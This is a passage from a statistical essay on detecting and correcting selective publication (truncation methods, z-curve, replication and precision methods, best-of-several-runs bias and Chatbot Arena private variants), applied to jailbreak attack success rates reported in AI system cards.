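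A shrunken z-score of −1.4 corresponds to a hazard ratio of about 0.80, so the best estimate is that the treatment reduces the hazard by about 20% instead of 30%. The treatment probably works, but an exact repetition of the trial would reach significance only about a third of the time.

These intervals are fairly narrow because −2.22 is in the range with plenty of data. The slope of the visible curve near 2.22 largely determines the estimate, as in the invented example.

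Estimates of the missing results are much less certain. Under the weakest assumption, studies of this kind produce between 1.2 and 3.1 non-significant results for every significant one. Assuming the blend of bell curves narrows the range to between 2.4 and 2.8, but most of that precision comes from the assumption. With only the 2018 data, the range under the weakest assumption is 0.9 to 4.5. The intervals for how common each z-score is also widen steadily as the z-score approaches zero, where the method has discarded all the data.

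This uncertainty remains even though Chen and colleagues prove that the distribution of the absolute value of μ is identified, meaning that unlimited results beyond 2.1 would determine it uniquely. The proof relies on the curve of all results being a blend of bell curves, which makes it so smooth that any stretch of it determines the rest. But priors that differ greatly near zero can produce almost the same curve beyond 2.1, so a tiny error in the visible part becomes a large one in the hidden part. Even a quarter of a million results leave errors big enough to have this effect.

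### A check on the Cochrane trials

The Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews provides a way to test the extrapolation. Its reviewers try to find every trial on a question, including unpublished ones, so researchers generally think it suffers less from publication bias. Chen and colleagues analysed 23,551 z-scores from the database, with and without the correction for selection. For the corrected analysis, they discarded every z-score below 2.1, which left 6,119.

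The corrected intervals contained the actual histogram at all values, including the range the method had not seen. This is the best evidence in the paper that the extrapolation can work on real data, although the intervals near zero were wide enough to fit many other histograms. The corrected analysis also found no clear sign of selection. Under the weakest assumption, a significant result could have been between 0.3 and 3.4 times as likely to appear as a non-significant one. In MEDLINE abstracts, it was at least 6.7 times as likely.

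Correcting for selection makes estimates less precise, even when there may be little selection to correct for. Assuming the blend of bell curves, the interval for the share of Cochrane trials with at least an 80% chance of a significant result was 10.1% to 11.4% without the correction and 6.7% to 12.5% with it. To test whether the smaller sample explained the wider interval, Chen and colleagues drew 6,119 results at random from the full set and analysed them without the correction. These intervals were wider than those from the full set but narrower than the corrected ones, so the smaller sample explains part of the extra width and the need to extrapolate explains the rest.

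### Z-curve and its confidence intervals

Psychologists have a simpler tool for the same purpose, which Schimmack and Bartoš used for their estimate of false findings in clinical trials. *Z-curve 2.0* (Bartoš and Schimmack, 2022) describes the method. It fits only the significant z-scores with a mixture of seven bell curves, centred on the whole numbers from 0 to 6 and each cut off at 1.96. It then extends the fitted curves below the cut-off to estimate the discovery rate among all tests, published or not.

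In their example, researchers test 100 true hypotheses and always detect the effect, then test 100 false ones, each with a 5% chance of a significant result. They get 105 significant results in 200 tests, so the discovery rate is 52.5%. If they leave 50 of the 95 non-significant results unpublished, 70% of the published results are significant, and the gap between the two percentages measures the selection.

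Most of the difficulty in estimating the number of tests comes from those with no true effect. Only one in 20 of these is significant, so each significant one represents 20 tests, while a significant result from the bell curve centred on 4 represents only about one. A small error in the weight on the curve centred on zero therefore changes the estimated number of tests about 20 times as much as the same error in the weight on the curve centred on 4.

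In *Concerns about the z curve method*, Erik van Zwet (2026) used simulated collections of 100 studies to demonstrate the problem. A quarter of the studies in each collection had no true effect, and the rest had a true value of 4. Such a collection has about 75 significant results, only one or two of them from studies with no effect. In 40 of 100 simulations, z-curve missed the no-effect group. Its 95% intervals for the discovery rate contained the true rate 65% of the time.

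Bartoš broadly accepted the result. He replied that the intervals come close to their stated reliability with 1,000 studies and that he had designed the tool for large collections. Schimmack objected that real literatures rarely consist of two such separate groups, and that significant results usually become steadily rarer as z-scores increase.

In a later post, *Once more about the z-curve method*, van Zwet (2026) tried a mixture that met this objection. Each simulated collection had 100 tests, about 25 of them significant. The true discovery rate was 25%, but the estimates averaged 35%, and the intervals contained the true value 89% of the time. Bartoš then added a warning to the software for collections with fewer than 300 significant results.

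Schimmack considers that warning unnecessary. His *Concerns About Z-Curve* (Replication Index, 2026) reports a simulation of 192 conditions, each with exactly 50 significant results. The intervals contained the true discovery rate 96% of the time on average. In the 5% of simulations where significant results became more common just above the cut-off instead of rarer, the figure was 83%, and the errors were mostly overestimates. The average depends on which conditions the simulation includes, so it is compatible with the failures van Zwet reported. Both men have a stake in the question, since Schimmack helped create z-curve and van Zwet co-authored the method from Chen and colleagues.

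The software calculates its intervals with a bootstrap, which generates many artificial data sets resembling the original, refits the model to each, and uses the spread of the answers to measure uncertainty. This can fail badly when the first fit gives the no-effect group a weight of zero. The artificial data sets then show no sign of that group, so nearly every refit also gives zero. The resulting interval runs from zero to zero, which implies complete certainty about the weight, even though it is the quantity the data are least informative about.

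Larger collections do not always solve the problem. Chen and colleagues simulated 10,000 tests at a time, with true values that fitted z-curve's assumptions exactly. Z-curve's intervals for how common each result is were still too narrow, especially below the cut-off, partly because the fitting routine often stopped before reaching the best fit. In another simulation, without z-curve, bootstrap intervals for the chance that a result has the right sign contained the true value less than 70% of the time for results below the cut-off. Chen and colleagues' own method gave intervals that were reliable in these tests but considerably wider.

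### The constant-probability assumption in system cards

Like Hung and Fithian's repair for false discovery rates, all these methods require every result within the retained range to be equally likely to be published. In the MEDLINE analysis, a result with a z-score of 2.2 must be as likely to be published as one with a z-score of 6. *Star Wars at Central Banks* (2021), a Reserve Bank of Australia study of bias in economic research, makes the same assumption for a related method called the p-curve and describes that method's assumptions as weak. Chen and colleagues call equal publication probability a strong assumption, since reporting only the best of several results would violate it.

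The assumption is somewhat plausible in medicine, because significance at the 5% level is a shared standard and a result that meets it already counts as a success, but it may not hold even there. In *A Response to Pek et al.’s Commentary on Z-Curve*, Schimmack and Soto (2026) discuss critics' simulations in which z-curve overestimates the discovery rate because researchers also suppress significant results with small effects. Schimmack and Soto concede that the critics are right about this and that z-curve cannot detect such suppression, but they find little direct evidence that it is common.

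System cards have no equivalent standard. An attack success rate of 4% is not a success that 6% just misses, so a developer's willingness to publish might decline gradually as the rate rises. Tweedie's formula shows what happens then. The published curve is the full curve multiplied by the publication probability, so the slope of its logarithm is the sum of two slopes. An analyst who treats the published curve as complete gets an estimate that is wrong by

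error = s² × (slope of the logarithm of the publication probability)

A constant publication probability has a slope of zero and causes no error. If each extra percentage point of attack success instead makes publication about 15% less likely, the slope is −0.16. With the three-point standard error from the earlier example, every estimate is then 3² × 0.16, or about 1.4 points, too low.

The decline could not be detected from the published rates alone. If all the observed rates form a bell curve centred on 15% with a standard deviation of five points, the published ones form a bell curve centred on 11% with the same standard deviation and no gap, jump or missing half. An analyst who applied a truncation correction to any part of this curve would still put the centre at 11%, even with unlimited data. Detecting the decline would take evidence from outside the card, such as independent repetitions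 of the tests.

The direction of a result probably also affects whether it is published. Chen and colleagues say their model does not cover selection by sign, and they had good reason to ignore signs in medical abstracts. In a system card the sign matters, because a rise in attack success is bad news for the developer. Suppose a developer publishes every significant improvement on its previous model and withholds every significant regression. If true improvements and regressions are equally common and equally large, withholding the regressions does not change the distribution of the absolute z-scores. The method would estimate the published improvements correctly, but no one could tell from its output that an equal number of regressions was missing. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Instant card marks a significant decline with an asterisk, which is evidence against this extreme case, but a developer could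 still withhold the larger regressions.

*Z-Curve Plot* (Bartoš and Schimmack, 2025) suggests looking for selection in a histogram of z-scores. A sudden jump at 1.96 points to selection for significance, and a jump at zero points to selection by direction. This works best when the tests vary in size. Suppose every test in a card has 50 attempts and the reference value is 10%. Each additional successful attack raises the z-score by 0.47, so the histogram has gaps even if the developer publishes everything. The lowest possible z-score is −2.36, for no successes, and one success gives −1.89. Only one possible result on the safe side of the reference value is therefore beyond a cut-off of 2.1, so the histogram has no slope to measure there.

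### Too few results, and too closely related

The methods also assume independent results. For this reason, Chen and colleagues took only one z-score from each abstract, though they acknowledge that different papers may still share patients or data. The results in a system card come from one model and often share prompts, attack methods and an automated judge. If each pair among 40 results has a correlation of 0.2, their average is about as precise as the average of four or five independent results.

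Taking one result per card would reduce the dependence but leave very little data. Reuel and colleagues found only 186 release reports. Many would have no comparable test, and the analyst would have to discard every result outside the retained range. Results from different cards would still be related, because developers release successive versions of similar models.

A small collection can still be informative under ideal conditions. In the example where 2.4 should shrink to 1.2, suppose an analyst has 30 published results and knows that the prior is a bell curve centred on zero, the results are independent and the cut-off is exactly 2.1. The estimate for 2.4 will then usually fall between roughly 0.3 and 1.6, which is imprecise but enough to show that 2.4 is an overestimate.

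That conclusion depends on the assumed bell curve, and 30 results are too few to test that assumption. They also can't show how many tests are missing. A test with no true effect has a 3.6% chance of a result beyond 2.1, so three such results among the 30 would imply about 84 tests with no true effect. The analyst can't reliably tell whether the 30 include three such results or none. Even the estimate for a wholly simulated literature can be very uncertain. With 300 published studies, Bartoš and Schimmack (2025) estimated that 868 were missing, with an interval from 399 to 2,002.

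More flexible assumptions about the prior would reflect the uncertainty more honestly but give less precise estimates. For the MRSA trial, replacing the blend of bell curves with any smooth curve widened the interval for the shrunken z-score from 0.07 to 0.57, even with 247,447 results to draw on. With a few dozen results, the same flexibility would make the interval too wide to correct a published rate. An analyst therefore has to assume the shape of the prior to get a usable estimate, and the estimate will largely reflect that choice.

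## Estimating how publication depends on the result

Corrections for truncated data assume that every result in the retained range is equally likely to be published. A more general approach tries to estimate the probability of publication. *Identification of and Correction for Publication Bias* (Andrews and Kasy, 2019) describes two ways to do this. The replication method compares published results with independent repeats of the same tests, and the precision method compares precise results with imprecise ones.

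### The likelihood of a published result

Suppose a test has a true value μ and gives a z-score from a bell curve centred on μ with variance 1. The developer publishes a z-score of z with probability p(z). Among tests with that true value, the curve describing how common each published result is will be

f(z | μ) = p(z) φ(z − μ) / P(μ)

As before, φ is the height of the bell curve and P(μ) is the chance that a test with true value μ leads to a published result. Truncation is the special case in which p(z) is constant within some range and zero outside it.

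Multiplying p(z) by a constant multiplies P(μ) by the same constant, so the constant cancels. A developer that publishes all its low attack success rates and a tenth of its high ones produces the same mixture of results as one that publishes a tenth of the low rates and a hundredth of the high ones. Published results can therefore identify p(z) only up to a constant factor. They might show that low rates are ten times as likely to be published as high ones, but not whether a card's 40 results came from 60 tests or 600.

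An analyst can correct a published result without knowing that factor. Andrews and Kasy's estimate is the true value at which half of the published results from such tests would be higher than this one and half lower. Whatever the true value is, the estimate is too high half the time and too low half the time, so it needs no prior.

For example, suppose a developer is ten times as likely to publish an attack success rate below 10% as one above it. It publishes a rate of 9% with a standard error of two points, so the z-score relative to 10% is −0.5. The corrected estimate is 10.4%, which is above the threshold. If the developer were only three times as likely to publish a rate below 10%, the corrected estimate would be 9.8%, which is below it.

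The correction is smaller for results far from any cut-off. If researchers are ten times as likely to publish significant results as insignificant ones, the correction lowers a published z-score of 2.2 to about 1.1 but hardly changes a z-score of 4. Andrews and Kasy suggest that readers with a view about how selection works in a field can use such corrections to see how much selection matters. But outsiders have little basis for judging whether a system card reflects a threefold or a tenfold preference for significant results, so they need a way to estimate that preference.

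### Comparing published results with repeats

Suppose outsiders repeat every published test once, with the same number of attempts, and report every repeat. Let f(a, b) describe how common it is for the original z-score to be a and the repeat to be b. If g(μ) is the prior and C is the overall share of tests that the developer publishes, then

f(a, b) = p(a) × ∫ φ(a − μ) φ(b − μ) g(μ) dμ / C

Swapping a and b leaves the integral unchanged, because the original and the repeat are equally noisy measurements of the same true value. If p is constant, the pairs are symmetric, and an original of 1 with a repeat of 3 is as common as the reverse. Otherwise,

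f(b, a) / f(a, b) = p(b) / p(a)

Suppose that in 30 pairs only the original is significant, and in three pairs only the repeat is. Without selection, the two kinds of pair would be equally common. The ratio of 30 to 3 therefore implies that significant results are ten times as likely to be published as insignificant ones. Pairs in which both results are significant, or neither is, do not affect this ratio. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 3 to about 51, because there are only three pairs of the rarer kind.

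Repeats often use larger samples than the originals, which makes them more precise. An analyst can allow for this by, in effect, adding random noise to the repeats until they are only as precise as the originals. If the repeats are less precise, the analyst has to remove noise mathematically instead.

The method assumes that selection affects only the originals. It would fail if researchers published repeats mainly when they contradicted the original result.

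A simpler statistic, the share of significant results that are significant again on repetition, is a poor measure of selection. Vu (2022), in *Can the Replication Rate Tell Us About Publication Bias?*, considers a drug whose true effect is 2.5 standard errors. Researchers choose the size of each repeat to give it a 90% chance of success if the original estimate is right. About 77% of repeats succeed whether the original researchers published everything, published only significant results, or favoured insignificant ones. The rate is the same because it counts only significant originals. Their estimates average 2.99 standard errors, partly through luck, so the repeats are too small and, on average, have less than a 90% chance of detecting the true effect.

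Vu used the original studies and the planned size of the replications to predict the replication rate in a set of economics experiments. The predicted rate was 60% and the actual rate was 61%. For psychology, the predicted rate was 54% and the actual rate was 36%, so something else probably contributed there. Therefore, if an outside test fails to confirm a developer's best result, that alone is not evidence that the developer hid other results.

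### Comparing precise results with imprecise ones

The precision method compares small studies with large ones, so it needs no repeats. Suppose the true effect is 1 in every study, and the standard error is 0.2 in large studies and 1 in small ones. Nearly every large study is significant, so selection hardly affects them and their published results average 1.0. Only about 17% of the small studies are significant. If insignificant results are a tenth as likely to be published as significant ones, the published small studies average about 1.9, and the gap between the two averages is evidence of selection.

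True effects can also vary between studies if they are unrelated to the standard errors. The results of imprecise studies should then look like those of precise studies with extra noise, which widens the spread but leaves the average unchanged. Andrews and Kasy prove that departures from this pattern identify both the prior and, up to a constant factor, p(z), if the standard errors vary continuously over some range.

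They describe the assumption that true effects are unrelated to standard errors as strong. Researchers who expect a small effect may plan a large study to detect it, so precise studies would have smaller true effects even if every result were published. Bartoš, Maier and colleagues (2022), in *Footprint of publication selection bias on meta-analyses*, surveyed more than 68,000 meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies. They warn that a link between effect size and standard error can reflect genuine differences between studies. They still treat the link as a probable sign of selection when it recurs across many meta-analyses, but there are far fewer system cards in which to look for it.

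### Results from economics, psychology and the minimum wage

Andrews and Kasy applied both methods to two projects that had systematically repeated published experiments. One repeated 18 laboratory experiments from two leading economics journals. The other was the psychology project that Hung and Fithian also analysed, in which 73 of the 100 studies had suitable test statistics. The table shows how likely a result was to be published, relative to a result significant at the 5% level, with standard errors in brackets.

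| Field and result | Replication method | Precision method |
|---|---|---|
| Economics, not significant at 5% | 2.9% (2.8) | 3.8% (5.1) |
| Psychology, not significant at 10% | 0.9% (0.5) | 1.7% (0.9) |
| Psychology, significant at 10% but not at 5% | 20.5% (8.7) | 30.6% (13.5) |

Significant economics results were more than 30 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones, according to the replication method. The estimated probability of publishing an insignificant result, relative to a significant one, has a standard error nearly as large as the estimate itself. Even if the true value were two standard errors higher, significant results would still be about 12 times as likely to be published. Some of this difference comes from the replicators, who chose the most important significant finding from each paper, so the estimate describes the chance that a result was both published and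 chosen for replication.

Correcting for selection changed many conclusions. In economics, the number of original results whose 95% interval excluded zero fell from 16 of 18 to 6. In psychology, it fell from 62 to 28.

The two methods gave similar answers, which supports the precision method's assumption in these fields. This support is only partly independent, because both methods used the same original results and assumed that publication depended only on the z-score.

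The third application had no repeats and relied on the precision method alone. It used 1,000 estimates from 37 studies of how the minimum wage affects employment in the United States. Insignificant results were about 30% as likely to appear as significant results showing that a higher minimum wage reduces employment. Correcting for this selection reduced the average effect from 0.041 to 0.018.

The minimum-wage analysis also estimated how selection depends on a result's direction, which matters more for AI safety. Significant results showing that a higher minimum wage increases employment seemed to be 70% as likely to be published as significant results showing that it decreases employment. The figure was about 23% with a bell-shaped prior and 117% with a method that assumed no particular shape for the prior. Even with 1,000 estimates, the analysis could not show whether researchers favoured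 one direction.

A smaller collection gave even less stable estimates. In an online supplement, Andrews and Kasy analysed 22 estimates of how mass treatment for parasitic worms affects children's weight. In one version of their model, insignificant results appeared 2.5 times as likely to be included as significant ones, with a standard error of 1.9. A version that let the chance of inclusion depend on an estimate's sign instead pointed to strong selection against negative estimates. Only one estimate was both negative and significant, and Andrews and Kasy advise caution about both findings.

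### Attack success rates and their standard errors

Meta-analysts disagree about whether the usual tests for publication bias suit proportions. A medical review, *Magnitude of standard precautions practices among healthcare workers in health facilities*, describes the objection that a proportion with no comparison group has no "positive" result for journals to prefer. That objection is weaker for attack success rates, because a developer has a reason to prefer low ones.

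A proportion's standard error depends on the true rate, which is a more serious problem for the precision method. The table shows this on three scales for tests with 200 independent attempts.

| True rate | Standard error of the rate | Standard error of the log odds | Standard error after the arcsine transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7 points | 0.71 | 0.035 |
| 10% | 2.1 points | 0.24 | 0.035 |
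| 30% | 3.2 points | 0.15 | 0.035 |

Suppose a developer publishes every test it runs. On the ordinary scale, the tests with larger standard errors will also have higher attack success rates. An analyst who assumed that true rates and standard errors were unrelated would take this as a sign of selection, as in the example of the small studies that averaged 1.9. The analyst would conclude that the developer had withheld low rates, and would correct the published rates downwards.

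*The Incidence of Contrast-Induced Nephropathy and the Need of Dialysis*, a review of kidney injuries, used log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. On that scale, low rates have larger standard errors. Even if no results were missing, the same analyst would reach the opposite conclusion, that the developer had withheld high rates, and would correct the published rates upwards.

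The arcsine transformation avoids this by replacing each rate with the angle whose sine is the square root of the rate. With n independent attempts, the standard error of that angle in radians is about 1/(2√n), whatever the true rate is. *Seroprevalence of sheeppox and goatpox virus in Asia and African continent*, a veterinary review, used the transformation in its check for publication bias for this reason. The approximation is poor for very low rates in small tests. If the true rate is 1%, about 60% of 50-attempt tests will have no successes, so the results do not form a bell curve on any scale.

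After the transformation, differences in precision come only from differences in sample size. If every test in a card has 200 attempts, every result has the same standard error, so the precision method has no differences to compare. If sample sizes vary, the method requires them to be unrelated to the true rates. But developers have good reasons to choose sample sizes that are related to the rates. They need many attempts to estimate a very low rate, and attacks that adapt to the model can cost more to run than a fixed list of prompts. Suppose a developer makes 1,000 attempts with ordinary harmful requests, which succeed 1% of the time, and 100 with adaptive attacks, which succeed 30% of the time. The less precise test again has the higher rate, even after the transformation.

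An analyst could compare only tests of the same type, but each group would then have very few results. The problem also arises in empirical Bayes without selection. *Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters* (2022) notes that popular methods assume true values are independent of standard errors. *Normal approximations in nonparametric empirical Bayes* (2026) calls this assumption an important restriction. It describes a remedy that estimates how the average and spread of true values change with the standard error, then removes that pattern before shrinking the results. This remedy suits a complete set of results, but when some are missing, part of the pattern may be evidence of selection, which the remedy would also remove.

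### When developers judge the true rate

Selection can be undetectable from the published results even if the standard errors are unrelated to the true effects. Faridani (2025), in *When is p-hacking detectable?*, proves this for an editor who publishes each result with a probability equal to the chance, given that result, that the true effect is above some threshold. The published results then have the same distribution as a complete set of results from a field in which every true effect is above the threshold.

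A developer could follow the same rule with attack success rates. Suppose the true rates of its tests form a bell curve with a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of three percentage points, and each test has a standard error of three points. The developer publishes each result with a probability equal to the chance, given the test's result, that the true rate is below 10%. The published rates will average 7.6% and have the same distribution as if the developer had run only the tests with true rates below 10% and published them all. But a third of the published tests will have true rates above 10%.

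Comparing precise tests with imprecise ones would not help. Faridani shows that the published estimates and standard errors can together still look complete. This does not contradict Andrews and Kasy's proof, which assumes that publication depends only on the z-score. Under Faridani's rule, publication depends on the estimate and the standard error separately.

Repeats would reveal the selection. If the developer had published everything and all its true rates were below 10%, the repeats would also average 7.6%, but under the selective rule they would average 8.8%.

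A developer may also know more than the test result shows. If its own staff have found a weakness that the official test missed, it might withhold a reassuring 8% that it knows to be wrong. It could also withhold an alarming result that it believes is a fluke because of other tests. Two tests with the same z-score then have different chances of publication, and p(z) becomes p(z, μ), which depends on the true value as well as the result.

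In this case, the precision method no longer works, but Andrews and Kasy prove that repeats still allow a correction. Suppose outsiders repeat many tests with a published rate of 8%. The average rate in the repeats estimates the average true rate among tests published at 8%, whatever the developer's reasons for publishing them. The correction requires only the distribution of published results for each true value, which an analyst can recover with enough repeats at each published value.

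This does not reveal p(z, μ) itself. Publishing half as many of the tests with a given true value has the same effect on the published results as running half as many. If a developer never publishes a test when it knows the true rate is above 30%, repeats of its published tests will not show whether it ran one such test or 50.

Andrews and Kasy checked whether publication depended on the true effect in the economics and psychology projects. They found no significant evidence that it did, with p-values of 0.48 and 0.38. With only 18 and 73 studies, the checks could easily have missed a moderate dependence.

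### Outside tests as replications

The replication method is therefore more promising for system cards, but it needs repeats that estimate the same quantity as the original tests. Outside tests of an AI model often estimate a different quantity. Developers update their models and safeguards after release, which can change the true rate, and outsiders may lack the training snapshots, testing software or model settings behind the published results.

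Changes to a system between the original test and the repeat can look like selective publication. Suppose a developer publishes every test, each with a true rate of 10% and a standard error of three percentage points. Outsiders then repeat the tests without one of the safeguards, which raises the true rate to 13%. Half of the original results are below 10%, but only 16% of the repeats are. Pairs with a low original and a high repeat are 5.3 times as common as the reverse, so an analyst would conclude that the developer strongly favours publishing low rates. If the developer had instead fixed some weaknesses before the outsiders began, the repeated results would be too low and could hide real selection.

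The 2017 preprint by Andrews and Kasy includes a consistency check that might seem to solve this problem. For any three results a, b and c, the model requires that

[f(b, a) / f(a, b)] × [f(c, b) / f(b, c)] × [f(a, c) / f(c, a)] = 1

But if the true rates form a bell curve and the tests are equally precise, the pairs still pass this check when every repeat is raised by the same amount. That increase has the same effect on the pairs as a publication probability that falls by a constant percentage with each extra point of attack success. The outsiders would need other evidence that they had tested the same system.

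They would also have to report every repeat. A developer that can veto an evaluator's findings could introduce selection into the repeats. Outside researchers may also introduce it, by choosing to repeat scores that look suspiciously good or by publishing only when they disagree with the developer. *GardenBench* (2026), a language model benchmark paper, notes that outside researchers have reported lower scores than developers on certain benchmarks. Selective publication by developers could cause this, but so could weaker elicitation by outsiders or their choice of which scores to check. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reproduced 30 published attack success rates with a mean gap of +0.26 percentage points. However, they reworked reproductions that fell well short of the published figure, so the small mean gap is weak evidence against selection.

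Detecting that publication depends on the result would take many repeats, but not an impossible number. Suppose a developer is three times as likely to publish rates below its threshold as above it. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, an analyst would need roughly 30 pairs in which the original and the repeat fell on opposite sides of the threshold. If the true rates are centred on the threshold and vary about as much as the chance errors, roughly a third of pairs will be of this kind, so outsiders would have to repeat about 90 published tests.

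Public records already contain more pairs than that, though not specifically for attack success rates. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a database covering 49,865 combinations of a model and a benchmark, 98.2% of which have results from only one party. Both the developer and an outside evaluator reported results for 180 combinations. For these, the database fields for the basic details needed to rerun a test were all empty in the developers' entries, and on average 16.6% were filled in the outside evaluators' entries. An analyst who found that the developers' scores were consistently better could not tell whether the developers had published selectively or had tested under different conditions.

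## Reporting the best of several hidden runs

The selection models so far assume that a result's chance of publication depends on that result alone. If a developer runs a test several times and publishes only the lowest attack success rate, the chance also depends on the other runs. The developer puts a rate of 7% in the card if the other runs gave 9% and 11%, but not if one of them gave 6%.

If only the lowest attack success rate from several runs is published, it will tend to be too low, even if every run was fair. This is the winner's curse, named after auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated what the lot was worth. In general, the best of k noisy scores tends to overstate the true score of whatever achieved it. Let F(x) be the chance that one score falls below x. The chance that k independent scores all fall below x is F(x)ᵏ, which is smaller than F(x)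 unless F(x) is 0 or 1. The best score is therefore higher on average than a single score, by the area between the curves F(x) and F(x)ᵏ. When low scores are good, as with attack success rates, the same argument shows that the best score tends to be too low.

### The lowest of 27 runs

Suppose a model's true attack success rate is 10% and each run of a test makes 200 independent attempts, so the standard error is 2.1 points. If the developer does 27 independent runs and publishes the lowest rate, that rate will average about 5.8%. The largest of 27 draws from a standard bell curve averages about 2.0, so the lowest run is typically about two standard errors below the truth. (The bell curve is an approximation, and exact binomial probabilities give 6.0%.)

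Reporting only the best run also raises the false positive rate of a significance test. A model with a true rate of exactly 10% has a 3.2% chance of passing a 200-attempt test for being below 10%, but a 58% chance of passing at least once in 27 independent runs of the test.

Runs are often not independent. If they all use the same prompts, an easy set of prompts lowers every rate at once. Suppose the errors in any two runs have a correlation of ρ. Each error then has a shared part, with a fraction ρ of the variance, and a separate part with the rest. The shared part moves all the runs together, so it gives the developer nothing to choose between. If eₖ is the average of the largest of k draws from a standard bell curve, then

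average lowest rate = true rate − eₖ × √(1 − ρ) × standard error

With 27 runs and a correlation of 0.9, the average lowest rate is 10 − 2.0 × 0.316 × 2.1, or about 8.7%.

| Number of runs | Average lowest rate, independent runs | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.8% | 9.2% | 9.6% |
| 5 | 7.5% | 8.3% | 9.2% |
| 10 | 6.7% | 7.7% | 9.0% |
| 27 | 5.8% | 7.0% | 8.7% |
| 100 | 4.7% | 6.2% | 8.3% |

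The first few runs add most of the bias from selection. A high correlation between runs limits this bias but not the ordinary chance error. With a correlation of 0.9, the error shared by all the runs is typically about 2.0 points in either direction, which is more than the 1.3 points of bias from choosing the lowest of 27.

When a test is large, reporting only the best of several runs changes the result little. The 9.26% that Anthropic reported for Fable 5.1 has a standard error of at most about 0.32 points for the 40 scenarios tested. Choosing the lowest of 27 such runs would have reduced the figure by no more than about 0.65 points, though nothing suggests that Anthropic ran the test repeatedly.

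Selection can also make a reported rate too high. Suppose a researcher tests 27 versions of a jailbreak 200 times each, and every version has a true success rate of 10%. If the researcher publishes only the best result, the reported rate will be between 14% and 15% on average.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of companies testing many variants and publishing one comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models on general quality rather than safety. Users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into a score for each model, and the larger the gap between two scores, the more often the higher-scoring model should win.

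*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies were testing unreleased models on the leaderboard under code names. The researchers collected 5,864 of its contests between January and March 2025 and asked the models who had made them. From the replies, they traced 27 private variants to Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten to Google, though some attributions rest on only one or two replies. The companies did not have to publish the scores of variants they chose not to release. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

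They simulated the effect by recording the highest estimated score in a family of variants whose true scores average 1200. The paper reports the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten variants in a summary but about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text.

They also tried it on the real leaderboard. Two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

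LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, it objected that the simulated gain depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much scores vary, and put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It added that its policy, published in March 2024, lets any company test private variants, and that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error.

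Choosing the highest of several scores that differ only by chance produces a winner's curse, even if their margins of error overlap. The identical copies had margins of about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11. The higher of two such scores would be about 6 points too high on average, and the highest of 27 would be about 22 points too high. LMArena's argument that the effect is small is stronger, because the standard error falls as votes accumulate.

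LMArena had first replied that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases, so companies cannot simply report their highest score. The programmer Simon Willison found the reply disappointing because it did not address cherry-picking. A company can still release whichever variant scored highest.

LMArena's other defence is that a released model keeps collecting votes. If it gets as many votes after release as before, the bias from selection roughly halves. LMArena promised that if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. A rate in a system card normally gets no new attempts after publication, so any bias in it stays.

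Reporting only the best of several runs inflates the score more when the test is noisier. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) used Chatbot Arena data to study scoring by AI judges. Designing the test to average out more of the noise reduced the potential range of this kind of gaming by roughly 43%.

### How many hidden variants a result can survive

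An outsider who suspects hidden variants usually doesn't know how many there were or how similar they were. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) ask how many there could be before a published result lost its statistical support, rather than trying to estimate the actual number.

In their setting, a company privately scores k variants, submits the best, and beats a rival's model by some margin. The null hypothesis is that none of the k variants is truly better than the rival. A false claim is most likely when all of them are exactly as good as the rival, so Yang and Chen do the calculation for that case. They scale the scores so that each one's chance error has a variance of 1. Let ρ_w be the correlation between the scores of two variants, and ρ_b the correlation between a variant's score and the rival's. The chance that the winning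 margin M exceeds m is then

Pr(M > m) = average over G of [1 − Φ((m − G)/√(1 − ρ_w))ᵏ]

Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. G is the part of the error that all k margins share, and follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1 + ρ_w − 2ρ_b. Once G is fixed, the remaining errors are independent, so the chance that all k margins stay below m is the chance that a single margin does, raised to the power k. Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance that at least one exceeds m.

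The analyst sets m to the published margin and increases k until the probability passes 5%. The last value of k before that is the largest number of variants for which the claim still meets the 5% threshold. Repeating this for different values of ρ_w gives a sensitivity curve. For example, a claim might still meet the threshold with 17 hidden variants if every pair has a correlation of at least 0.56, and with more variants if the correlations are higher.

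The correction is smaller when the variants are more similar. When ρ_b is 0.5, a claim about a single model requires a z-score of 1.645. A claim about the best of 27 variants requires 2.68 if ρ_w is 0.56, the same as for the best of 14 independent variants, and 2.31 if ρ_w is 0.86, the same as for the best of about five.

The method also works when a developer compares an attack success rate with a fixed limit. The limit has no chance error, so the correlation between the margins equals the correlation between the runs. The formula gives the same thresholds here as for two models with ρ_b = 0.5. For 200 attempts, the table converts Yang and Chen's thresholds into the highest published rate that would still support, at the 5% level, a claim that the true rate is below 10%.

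| Hidden runs | Independent | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.7 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5% | 6.5% | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| 10 | 4.6% | 4.8% | 5.1% | 5.6% |
| 27 | 3.9% | 4.2% | 4.6% | 5.3% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.5% | 4.0% | 5.0% |

These limits are approximate because they use the bell curve. With exact binomial probabilities, the limit is 6.0% for a single run, slightly stricter than in the table, and 3.5% for 100 independent runs, slightly looser. A published rate of 5% would meet the limit for ten runs if their correlation was 0.7, but it would meet the limit for 27 runs only if the correlation was above about 0.8. A reader can say this without claiming that the developer did more than one run.

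### Choosing the correlation

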